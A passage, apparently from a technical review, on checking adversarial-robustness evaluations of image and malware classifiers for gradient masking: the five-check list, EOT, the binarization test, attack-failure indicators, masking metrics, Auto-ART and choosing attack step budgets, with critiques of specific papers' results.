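On CIFAR-10, the corresponding network correctly classified 86.3% of clean images, 84.8% of the ready-made adversarial examples used as the black-box attack, and 72.3% of images under PGD. Bender and colleagues took PGD's greater success as a sign that the network was not masking its gradients. But the black-box attack lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, so PGD could have beaten it even while missing most of the adversarial examples within the budget. The same ready-made examples lowered an ordinary network's accuracy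 from 90.4% to 58.0%, but they were nearly useless against this network, which had trained on similar ones.

Comparing white-box and black-box attacks is worthless if the black-box attack is weak, because almost any white-box attack can beat it, even one that follows poor gradients. A better test uses a black-box attack that makes many queries to the defended model, or transfers adversarial examples from a substitute model that the evaluator trained in the same way.

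Even a good black-box attack can miss masking if the defence hinders it too. For example, if a score-based attack makes tiny changes to the pixels, the defence that rounds pixel values to one decimal place will usually leave the scores unchanged, so the attack gets no more information than PGD about which direction to move in. False alarms occur mostly when one attack is given more computation than the other. If a query attack with thousands of queries beats ten steps of PGD, the evaluator should rerun PGD with more steps and restarts before concluding that the gradients are masked.

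### Unbounded attacks and the grey image

An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck. No classifier can be robust to that, so an unbounded attack should succeed on every image. If it doesn't, the attack is not working properly against the model.

An evaluator can check this without an infinite budget. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 0.5. Every possible pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle value:

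$$|x_i - 0.5| \le 0.5 \quad\text{for every } x_i \in [0,1].$$

The attacker can therefore turn every image in the test set into the same uniform grey picture. A deterministic classifier gives that picture one label, say "frog". If the test set has ten classes of equal size, "frog" is correct for 10% of the images, so the classifier's robust accuracy at this budget is at most 10%, whatever its design.

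More generally, if $\pi_c$ is the share of test images in class $c$, then at a budget of 0.5

$$R^* \le \max_c \pi_c .$$

The limit is 1% for 100 classes of equal size, but it is much less useful for unbalanced data. If 90% of the files in a test set are harmless, a detector that labels the grey input "harmless" can score 90%.

The argument changes slightly for a classifier that gives random answers, which may label the grey picture "frog" on one run and "ship" on the next. With ten equal classes it still gets 10% right on average, but it may do slightly better in any one test by luck.

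An attacker needs no gradients, queries or knowledge of the model to make grey pictures. If a developer reports that PGD leaves 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, PGD has done far worse than this trivial attack, and the developer's results at smaller budgets deserve little trust. A working attack should get well below 10%, because it can also look for changes that fool the classifier on the frogs. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should reach 0% as long as the classifier uses at least two labels.

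The evaluator has to enlarge PGD's steps along with the budget. Forty steps of 0.001 can move a pixel value by only 0.04, so at a budget of 0.5 the attack will fail because its steps are too small. The budget also has to be large enough, and on handwritten digits 0.3 does not guarantee full success. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 0.5. The plateau below 100% that Boenisch and colleagues saw at 0.3 was therefore a reason to investigate, but did not by itself prove masking.

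Passing the unbounded-attack check gives little evidence about robustness at the budget in the developer's claim. When the attacker may change pixels by 0.5, even a crude direction can ruin the image. At 8/255, the attack may need a precise direction that masked gradients do not provide. At least one ensemble defence passed this check and later failed against an attack adapted to that defence.

### Random sampling

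In this check, the evaluator tries random changes, within the same perturbation budget, on the images where the gradient attack failed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more per image. If any of these changes causes a misclassification, the gradient attack missed an adversarial example that random sampling could find.

When random sampling beats a gradient attack, something is badly wrong with the gradient attack, because random search is very weak in high dimensions. In a linear model with 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size $m$, an attacker who follows the gradient can shift the weighted sum by $3{,}072\,\varepsilon m$. Random changes typically shift it by only $\sqrt{3{,}072}\,\varepsilon m$, or about $55\,\varepsilon m$. Even the best of 100,000 random patterns shifts the sum only about 8% as far as following the gradient does.

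For the same reason, most models pass, including many that mask their gradients. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of the permitted region around an image, 100,000 samples have a 63% chance of hitting at least one. If they fill one part in ten million, the chance is 1%. The check therefore detects only masking that hides fairly large regions of adversarial examples. Checking 500 surviving images also takes 50 million runs of the model.

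Randomised models can cause false alarms. If a model misclassifies an unchanged image once in every 1,000 runs, it will make about 100 mistakes in 100,000 trials, even if none of the changes to the image has any effect. The evaluator should therefore rerun the model several times on each apparent adversarial example and count only those it misclassifies consistently.

### Larger perturbation budgets

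An attacker with a budget of 0.06 may make every change allowed at 0.03 and many more. The best possible attack therefore cannot do worse as the budget grows:

$$\varepsilon' > \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; R^*(\varepsilon') \le R^*(\varepsilon).$$

If the success rate falls when the budget rises, the attack must have missed some adversarial examples, because those found at the smaller budget would still work. A level success rate is less conclusive, although Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to bring much more success.

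The accuracy of Bender and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under PGD stayed almost level as the attack budget grew. It was 73.2%, 73.1%, 73.0% and 73.0% at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.015, 0.035, 0.055 and 0.07, so PGD broke only another 0.2% of the images with more than four times the budget. Over the same range, the accuracy of an ordinary network with adversarial training fell from 58.3% to 10.3%.

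The attack could use a larger budget. When the network was trained without the stored adversarial examples, accuracy fell from 61.3% at the smallest budget to 34.3% at the largest. With the stored examples but without the new training penalties, it barely changed, going from 58.2% to 57.3%. The flat results therefore seem to come from training on stored examples. Bender and colleagues still concluded that their CIFAR-10 models did not appear to mask their gradients, because the ready-made examples were weaker than PGD. That black-box comparison is uninformative, and they overlooked a clear warning from this check.

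Accuracy can also stay level as the perturbation budget grows for reasons other than gradient masking. The digit classifier that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 has the same accuracy at every budget below 0.5, and then its accuracy drops sharply. Its gradients are zero everywhere, but below 0.5 there are no adversarial examples for an attack to miss. Photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, so this explanation is much less plausible for CIFAR-10.

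The more common false alarm comes from fixed step settings. Bender and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.001 in their main test at a budget of 0.03. An evaluator who kept those settings while raising the budget from 0.04 to 0.07 would see little increase in attack success, because PGD could move at most 0.04 from its starting point. The step size should grow with the budget, and each new attack can start from the best image found at the previous budget.

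A falling curve does not rule out masking, because measured accuracy can fall as the budget grows and still be too high at every point. For example, accuracy under PGD might fall from 75% to 45% while true robust accuracy falls from 60% to 20%.

### A defence that passed all five checks

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers had begun to treat the five checks as sufficient. They listed eight papers that did this and presented one of the defences as a counterexample.

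The defence is parametric noise injection. In its standard form, it adds random noise to the network's weights on every run:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $v_i$ is a weight, $\sigma$ reflects how widely the weights in that layer vary, and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of the noise. The network learns $\alpha_i$ during adversarial training. In the layerwise version, all the weights in a layer share one value of $\alpha_i$.

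Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image classifiers on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise, and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. For the noisy networks, they also ran PGD with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. They repeated the experiment with DeiT-S, a different type of network, on all 1,000 classes, averaging five gradients. The table gives the accuracy of the layerwise version.

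| Network and budget | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under plain PGD, the noise seems to add almost ten points to ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255. With EOT, the noisy network is more than six points less accurate than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, and PGD with EOT reduced the accuracy of every one below that of its noise-free baseline. The baselines had the same kind of adversarial training and lacked only the noise.

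The comparison with the baseline is slightly uneven because the EOT attack on ResNet-50 computed 25 times as many gradients as the attack on the baseline. The baseline might also have lost some accuracy if PGD had taken 25 times as many steps, so there is some doubt about whether the noise made the network less robust. The 60.60% figure still overstates the noisy network's robustness, because its accuracy fell to 44.50% under the EOT attack at the same perturbation budget.

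The counterexample has a bigger gap. Popovic and colleagues did not report running all five checks on their own networks. For the claim that the defence passes them, they relied on the 2019 paper by Rakin, He and Fan that introduced the defence. Their own results do show a pass on the one-step check, since FGSM left 71.24% accuracy on the noisy ResNet-50 at 4/255 and PGD left 60.60%. For the other four checks, the networks that reportedly passed were not the ones that EOT exposed. The evidence would be stronger if one team had run all five checks and EOT on the same network.

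Such a defence could still pass the checks because adversarial training had already given the network some real robustness and fairly useful gradients. The noise made those gradients less accurate without destroying them, so PGD still improved on FGSM and could reduce accuracy further with a larger budget. The black-box check would have given a warning in the totals only if the black-box attack had left accuracy below 60.60%, so an attack 17 points weaker than PGD with EOT would have missed the masking.

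Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist but concede that even the longer list may not cover every case. For instance, EOT would not help with a saturated model.

### The checklist in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still offer the checks as evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients. Three recent papers show how much the details of each check matter, though they can't show how common this practice is.

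Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) tested a malware detector that rounds its input features more coarsely when it is uncertain (*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*). White-box attacks succeeded 31.2% to 37.2% of the time. Among the black-box attacks, Square Attack succeeded 24.3% of the time with at most 5,000 queries, and HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted labels, succeeded 18.7% of the time with at most 3,000 queries. They concluded that the consistent results indicated "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

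But the attacks used different threat models. FGSM had a budget of 0.3 and PGD had 0.1, and the black-box results come with query limits but no perturbation budgets. A combination of BPDA and EOT, which the paper describes as its strongest adaptive attempt, succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 35.2% for plain PGD. An attack built to handle the detector's rounding and randomness should do at least as well as one that isn't, so either it had a smaller budget or it needed more tuning. Similar success rates from such different attacks are very weak evidence that nothing is masked.

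Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MPD-SGR*, studied spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses somewhat as nerve cells do. A pulse has no useful derivative, so an attacker needs a substitute, as in BPDA. They used two substitutes, one that approximates the derivative of each pulse at each moment and one that works from the average pulse rate. Their table marks both as "Pass" on all five checks.

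In their main results, PGD reduced the accuracy of the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network to 28.94% with the pulse-by-pulse substitute, but only to 43.12% with the rate-based one. The rate-based attack missed adversarial examples for at least 14% of the images, yet it also passed all five checks. This shows the checklist's weakness more directly than the noise-injection case does, because both numbers come from one network and one paper.

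Two of the passes rest on weak evidence. For the unbounded check, Jiang and colleagues reported that accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. An attacker can achieve this without gradients by turning every image grey. Jiang and colleagues did not run the random-sampling check as described. They argued instead, quoting an earlier paper, that a model can fail it only if gradient attacks find no adversarial examples. This is true of each image separately, but not of the test set as a whole. Even with the better substitute, PGD found no adversarial example for 28.94% of the images, and the check should sample around those. Jiang and colleagues measured average accuracy under random noise, whereas the check looks for the worst of 100,000 random changes to each image.

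*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a small module that rescales signals inside a network. The paper reports three properties as evidence against masking: accuracy fell as PGD took more steps, accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, and the black-box Square Attack was weaker than the white-box attacks in AutoAttack.

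All three results are as they should be, but PGD still overstated the module's benefit. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the module raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, a gain of 9.5 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, it raised accuracy from 44.28% to 47.28%, a gain of 3 points, or about a third of the gain under PGD.

Another of their experiments shows this more clearly. They trained a network with the module, then switched the module off for testing. Switching it back on raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 48.87% to 57.01%, but under AutoAttack only from 46.72% to 47.28%. At test time, then, the module mostly made PGD less effective. Most of the improvement that remained under AutoAttack was present with the module off, so it came from the training. Gonçalves and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the AutoAttack results, which are much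 more informative than the three checks.

How much a pass should reassure an auditor depends partly on how many masked defences the checks catch. In an invented example, 30 of 100 defences mask their gradients, and the checks catch half of these and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Then 78 defences pass, 15 of which are masked, so the chance of masking falls from 30% to 19%. If the checks caught 90% of the masked defences, it would fall to about 5%. The papers above do not measure the real rates, which also depend on the attacks used, since a check with a weak black-box attack catches almost nothing. To judge a pass, an auditor therefore needs the accuracy figures, perturbation budgets and attack settings behind it.

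## Can the attack itself be tested?

All five checks run on the model under test, and nobody knows how many adversarial examples that model has. An evaluator can instead build a similar model that certainly has adversarial examples and run the same attack on it. If the attack misses them there, its failure on the real model is little evidence of robustness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure called the binarization test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). They compare it to a unit test, which programmers use to check code on a case where they already know the right answer.

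### How the binarization test works

Most image classifiers have two parts. All the layers except the last form a feature extractor, $f^*$, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, the readout, computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. The binarization test keeps the feature extractor, so that the new model behaves as much like the original as possible, and replaces the readout. For each test image $x$, the evaluator takes five steps:

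1. Draw random points inside the permitted region around $x$, and add $x$ itself to this group.
2. Draw one or more points on the edge of the region, at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$.
3. Run both groups through $f^*$ and train a new readout, $g$, that labels the inner points 0 and the edge points 1.
4. Attack the new model, $h = g \circ f^*$, starting from $x$ and using the original evaluation's attack and settings.
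5. Try about as many random changes to $x$ as the attack had steps.

If $g$ separates the two groups perfectly, $h$ labels $x$ as 0 and every edge point as 1. Each edge point is within the perturbation budget and gets a different label from $x$, so it is an adversarial example. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

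For most defences they used 999 random inner points and a single edge point. They placed the edge point at a corner of the region, where every pixel value has moved by the full budget, and left a gap of 5% of the budget between it and the inner points. They also put the dividing line between the two labels very close to the planted example, so that few other points would count as adversarial. They rescaled the new readout to give logits in the same range as the old one, because replacing the readout could otherwise have removed the saturation that made the original attack fail.

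The random search measures how hard the test is. If PGD succeeds on 96% of the images and random search on 90%, the planted examples were easy to find, and PGD's score is little evidence that it is a strong attack. If random search succeeds on only 5%, the same score is much stronger evidence.

A test can also be too hard, because a single planted example may be harder to find than the real model's adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack scores close to 100%. The attack fails the test if it doesn't reach that score on any version, or if random search does about as well on the version where it does.

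Three attacks on one defence show the effect of the test's difficulty. The designers' own PGD attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.32%, a version of PGD from AutoAttack reduced it to 8.16%, and FAB, also from AutoAttack, reduced it to 0.71%. When the test was made harder by moving the dividing line closer to the planted example, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while FAB still succeeded on every image.

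If an attack fails the test, the evaluation is unreliable, but the defence may still be robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to finding an error in a proof, which leaves the theorem unproven but not necessarily false. They made the new readout vulnerable on purpose, and the original readout may not be vulnerable. Suppose someone evaluates an adversarially trained network using PGD with steps so small that the attack barely changes the image. The attack will fail the binarization test even though the network is fairly robust. The evaluator then has to fix the attack and measure the network again.

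### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. Eleven failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

One of the two defences was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The original attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images in the binarization test. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code. Some of the network's layers rescale signals using statistics that should stay fixed after training, but the code let these statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the statistics and increased PGD from 20 steps to 75. The test score rose to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

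Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. In one, by Sen and colleagues, the attack worked but received the wrong input. It tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected images that the model had already misclassified. The test can't detect this mistake because the predicted and correct labels are always the same in the new model. In the other, for a defence called Feature Scatter, the test was too easy to be informative, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time even with 9,999 inner points.

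All thirteen evaluations were flawed, so the results show how often the test catches a flawed evaluation, but not how often it rejects a sound one. The best evidence on false alarms comes from the stronger attacks that broke the thirteen defences. Nine of these passed the test and four failed. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that the four could be improved further, and the designers of one had already said so. For the other three, the test may instead have been too strict.

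### Detectors and other special cases

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs, so an attack has to fool the classifier without being rejected. In the regular version of the binarization test, the evaluator redraws the edge points until the detector accepts them, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists. Some attacks imitate the features of an accepted image from another class, so the evaluator also supplies reference points from outside the permitted region. In the experiments, these points were at 1.75 times the budget.

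But the detector was designed for the original classes and may reject almost nothing in the new task, so an attack that ignores it could pass. The inverted version addresses this by reversing the detector's decision. The detector now rejects the planted example, and the attack succeeds only if it finds an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack has to pass both versions, which is hard if it ignores the detector.

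The second newly broken defence was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Their original attack ignored the detector, and it scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a PGD attack that tried to fool the classifier and match the features of an ordinary image at the same time. This attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%.

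The test needs access to the model's internals and a readout that the evaluator can retrain. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted the test to an ensemble of readouts and to a classifier that picks the nearest of several class prototypes. A nearest-neighbour classifier would need its own version. Zimmermann and colleagues think a version may be impossible for classifiers that use generative models to judge how likely an image is under each class. The evaluator also has to skip any image for which no readout separates the two groups perfectly, though they had to skip only a few, all with one randomised defence.

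### Six indicators of attack failure

The binarization test shows that an attack is too weak, but not why. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) presents six indicators for finding the cause by monitoring a gradient attack. Each indicator corresponds to a particular fault and a repair.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA, or attack the logits directly |
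| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average gradients with EOT |
| Silent success | The final image does not fool the model, but an earlier one did | Return the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Build the whole defence into the attack |
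| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

To measure unstable predictions, the evaluator computes the loss $L_0$ at the image and the losses $L_1, \dots, L_s$ at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001:

$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big).$$

If the loss is 0.50 at the image and differs by 0.20 on average at the nearby points, $V$ is 0.4. Pintor and colleagues measured a $V$ of 0.41 for k-winners-take-all and 0.0006 for an ordinary adversarially trained network. K-winners-take-all is a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny changes to the image switch units on and off.

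The indicator for incomplete optimisation uses $B_i$, the best loss found up to step $i$. After $n$ steps, it divides the improvement over the last ten steps by the improvement over the whole attack:

$$D(x) = \frac{|B_n - B_{n-10}|}{|B_n - B_0|}.$$

If the best loss improved by 4.0 over 100 steps, including 0.3 in the last ten, $D$ is 7.5% and the attack should run for longer. For a ten-step attack that improves the loss at all, $D$ is always 100%, because the last ten steps are the whole attack. This can cause a false alarm, but the evaluator can check with little extra compute by adding steps.

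Silent success is a basic mistake in which an attack returns the last image on its path even if only an earlier one fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found it in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). They recommend repeating past evaluations that used this code.

The evaluator first checks for unavailable gradients and unstable predictions on ten images, since either fault would waste a full attack. After running the attack, the evaluator checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, applies the repairs, and reruns the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and none of these indicators is triggered, the evaluator finally tries an unbounded attack on ten images.

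### What the indicators found

Pintor and colleagues examined more than 15 models that handle images, audio or malware. These included seven image defences with flawed evaluations, each tested on 100 images. At least one indicator triggered for every original evaluation. The original attacks had left the defences with 32% to 95% accuracy, and the repaired attacks left them with 0% to 9%. For example, the accuracy of defensive distillation fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the logits directly. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell from 67% to 9%, but two indicators still triggered for some images, so even 9% may overstate its robustness.

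Two sound evaluations served as controls, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network, and neither triggered any indicator. But Pintor and colleagues set the 10% and 1% thresholds by looking at these same nine image models, which partly explains the clean separation.

Evaluators still need the indicators when they use automatic attacks. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using Croce and Hein's ratio of logit gaps. On the distilled network, the cross-entropy version left 99% accuracy and the ratio version left 0%. On a defence built around a detector, the cross-entropy version left 3% and the ratio version left 68%. Running only one version would have badly overstated the robustness of one of these defences. AutoAttack now warns users about random outputs and zero gradients, which covers part of what the indicators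 measure.

Outside image classification, three indicators triggered for an attack on MalConv, a neural network that detects Windows malware, which suggests that its measured robust accuracy of 26% is too high. None triggered for an attack on a linear detector of Android malware, even though the detector kept 58% accuracy when the attacker could add only five objects to each app. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the gradient could not mislead the attack.

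Pintor and colleagues also tested six published defences that claim robustness, using both versions of PGD from AutoAttack. The unconstrained-attack indicator triggered for all six, on between two and ten of the ten images tested, and they called every evaluation unreliable. This conclusion seems too strong, because they didn't repair these attacks and so didn't show that accuracy at the original budget would fall.

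However, *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) ran ordinary PGD with no limit on perturbation size against models from three of the same six papers, and the attack fooled them on every test image. The indicator may therefore have detected a problem with the attacks at very large perturbation budgets, which need not affect them at 8/255.

Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack may succeed even if no indicator triggers. An attack can converge smoothly on a local peak below the true maximum. The binarization test might catch this failure, and unlike the indicators, it also works for attacks that don't use gradients.

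### Loss-surface plots

An evaluator can also plot the loss around an image and look for shapes that would mislead an attack. The simplest way is to move the image along the loss gradient and record the loss at each distance. Gomes drew such plots for many CIFAR-10 images and found three typical patterns. In undefended networks, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. In robust networks, it rose much less. In networks that masked their gradients, it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell again.

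Pintor and colleagues plotted surfaces over two directions, one from the original image to the attack's final image and one they chose to display the fault. These plots can show an attack stuck on a plateau or turning back and forth on a jagged surface.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a plot of the loss over two directions leaves out nearly all the ways to change the image. The loss may look flat in both directions and still rise steeply in a third. If the loss rises over the first 0.001 and then falls, a plot with one point every 0.005 will also miss the rise. Saturation is especially misleading because the cross-entropy loss is then flat at zero, which looks like robustness. Plotting the gap between the logits would avoid this. Plots are therefore more useful for explaining why an attack failed than for showing that it worked.

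### Numerical masking metrics

Gomes wanted to measure how strongly a network masks its gradients, using a number that could be compared across networks. He tested several candidates on 25 CIFAR-10 networks. The simplest was the gradient norm, the average size of the loss gradient at the test images. A very large gradient can mean that the loss bends sharply near the image.

Two other metrics worked best. The first is the cosine similarity that Tramèr and colleagues had used, here between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to the same image. A low value is the warning sign. The second, PGD collinearity, compares the change $p^{(i)}$ at each of PGD's $I$ iterations with the change at the next:

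$$\frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{i=1}^{I-1}\cos\big(p^{(i)},\,p^{(i+1)}\big).$$

The similarity is low if PGD has to keep changing direction. The table gives attack results and similarities for four of the networks, all at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM / PGD / AutoAttack | Gradient norm | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 43.0% / 0% / 0% | 0.068 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
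| Adversarial training with PGD | 35.0% / 29.5% / 27.5% | 0.020 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| FGSM training after catastrophic overfitting | 73.0% / 0% / 0% | 0.397 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% / 67.5% / 39.0% | 0.021 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The network with catastrophic overfitting differs clearly from the one trained with PGD on every metric. But its similarity and collinearity almost match those of the undefended network, where no masking hinders PGD. Low values therefore suggest masking only if the network also appears to resist some attack.

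Feature Scatter is the defence whose flawed evaluation passed the binarization test. Its similarity of 0.48 is well below the 0.65 to 0.77 of nine other published defences, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy 28.5 points further than PGD did. The problem does not show in its gradient norm, which is nearly the same as that of the network trained with PGD.

Gomes points out that the metrics' values depend on the network's architecture, so an evaluator first needs a robust network of the same type for comparison. He also concedes that the metrics rest on intuition and experiments, not theory. The experiments are partly circular, because he judged the metrics partly by how well they tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and stronger attacks, and the FGSM–PGD similarity is itself a comparison of FGSM with a stronger attack. This similarity treats PGD's direction as correct, so if FGSM and PGD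 both follow the same misleading gradient, the similarity is high and the evaluator misses the masking.

### Auto-ART

Talluri also presents Auto-ART (2026), an open-source program that screens a model for masking before running longer attacks. Its main signal is called the "First-Order Stationarity Condition", but the formula given is the gradient norm. Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of masking. The full version also checks for a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results and for a gradient that is sensitive to noise. It flags a model if at least two of the three signals trigger.

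Talluri tested the screening on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It flagged two, Sehwag2021 with a norm of 0.11 and Wong2020Fast with 0.14. These were the two least robust models of the ten, and the norm generally increased as robust accuracy decreased. The flags may therefore reflect low robustness more than masking. Talluri did not report a stronger attack showing that either flagged model's accuracy had been overstated.

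Gomes's results suggest that the flag on Wong2020Fast is a false alarm. He measured an FGSM–PGD similarity of 0.69, which is normal for a robust model, and AutoAttack lowered the model's accuracy only seven points more than PGD did. He also measured a gradient norm of 0.011, less than a tenth of Talluri's figure. Gomes and Talluri may have scaled the images or averaged the loss differently, so it isn't safe to use a fixed threshold of 0.1 across programs.

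Talluri's main claim for Auto-ART is that it detects gradient masking 92% of the time. It caught 11 of 12 set-ups that Talluri says are known to mask their gradients but does not name. With only 12 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Talluri also chose the threshold of 0.1 to reach at least 92% on these same set-ups, so the figure doesn't show how well the program would do on new models. Elsewhere, Talluri describes the 92% as the share of flagged set-ups that were in fact masked, which is a different quantity.

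The design can also miss masking in a saturated model. Such a model has a gradient norm near zero, far below the threshold, and adding noise to the image is unlikely to change a gradient that rounds to zero. At most one of the three signals would then trigger, so the model would probably pass. Defensive distillation, perhaps the best-known case of masking, could go undetected for this reason.

Auto-ART also computes a Robustness Diagnostic Index, which compares the distance between classes in the network's features with the spread within each class. The index ranked the ten models much as AutoAttack did, with a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 means complete agreement. But when Talluri used it alone to detect masking, it caught only 42% of the known cases. The claim that the index is 30 times faster than AutoAttack is hard to check, because Talluri gives AutoAttack's running time as about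 360 seconds per model in one place and 1,080 to 5,420 seconds in another.

Talluri acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data and models, and that the gradient norm is less informative for defences with non-differentiable parts. Even so, the sample configuration file automatically fails any model the program flags for masking. An auditor using that setting could reject a sound model like Wong2020Fast and accept a saturated one.

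### Costs and gaps

Zimmermann and colleagues used about 2,500 GPU hours for their whole study, or roughly 190 per defence. The other methods need much less compute, but they miss more.

| Test | Fault it detects | Cost | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binarization test, regular version | An attack too weak to find planted adversarial examples | About 1,000 model runs per image, plus the original attack and a random search | Whether real adversarial examples are harder to find, and whether the evaluator gave the attack the right labels |
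| Binarization test, inverted version | An attack that ignores a detector | About the same again | Whether the attack is strong enough against the original classifier and detector |
| Six indicators of attack failure | Zero or unstable gradients, lost successes, too few steps, a poor copy of the model, or an attack stuck even without a limit | Little beyond the original attack, plus an unlimited attack on ten images | Whether the attack converged on a peak below the true maximum |
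| Loss-surface plot | Sharp bends, jagged surfaces and plateaus near an image | About 1,700 model runs per image for a 41-by-41 grid, plus a person's judgement | Every direction outside the plot |
| FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity | A gradient that changes direction within the budget | One FGSM attack and one short PGD attack per image | Masking that misleads FGSM and PGD in the same way |
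| Gradient norm | An unusually steep loss near the image | One gradient per image | Saturation, and masking with gradients of normal size |
| Auto-ART's screening | Large gradients, noisy gradients, or a black-box attack that beats a white-box one | About 15 seconds for the largest model tested | Saturation, and whether the thresholds work beyond ten CIFAR-10 models |

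## How much attack effort is enough?

When an attack passes such a test, the result applies only to the settings used. PGD with ten steps and PGD with 1,000 steps are in practice different attacks, and a developer can make many models look more robust by choosing the weaker one.

The evaluator has to keep to the perturbation budget, which is part of the developer's claim, but should make the search budget as large as time and money allow, because an attacker has no reason to stop at ten steps. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

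Queries are a partial exception, because a developer who offers a model over the internet can limit each customer's queries and may write that limit into the threat model. The robustness claim then covers only attackers who stay under the limit, so the developer also has to show that nobody can get around it by opening multiple accounts.

### Steps, step size and loss

Extra steps never weaken an attack that keeps the best image it has found. For a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of 1/255. Black-box attacks may need over 100,000 queries, and some gradient attacks have needed a million steps. The number of steps needed rises with the perturbation budget and falls as the steps get larger.

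Extra steps help little if they are the wrong size, since large steps overshoot a peak in the loss and tiny ones may never reach it. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD on several adversarially trained models with seven fixed step sizes, from twice the perturbation budget down to a hundredth of it. With every size, the loss tended to level off below the value their own attack, Auto-PGD, reached.

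Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as it runs. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget, which are large enough to explore the whole permitted region. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

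In Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 models, replacing the cross-entropy loss lowered average robust accuracy by four or five points, while adjusting the step size lowered it by one or two. With cross-entropy, the average was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size as it runs. The figures were 50.42% and 49.46% with the plain gap between logits, and 50.47% and 48.53% with their ratio of logit gaps.

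The ratio is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

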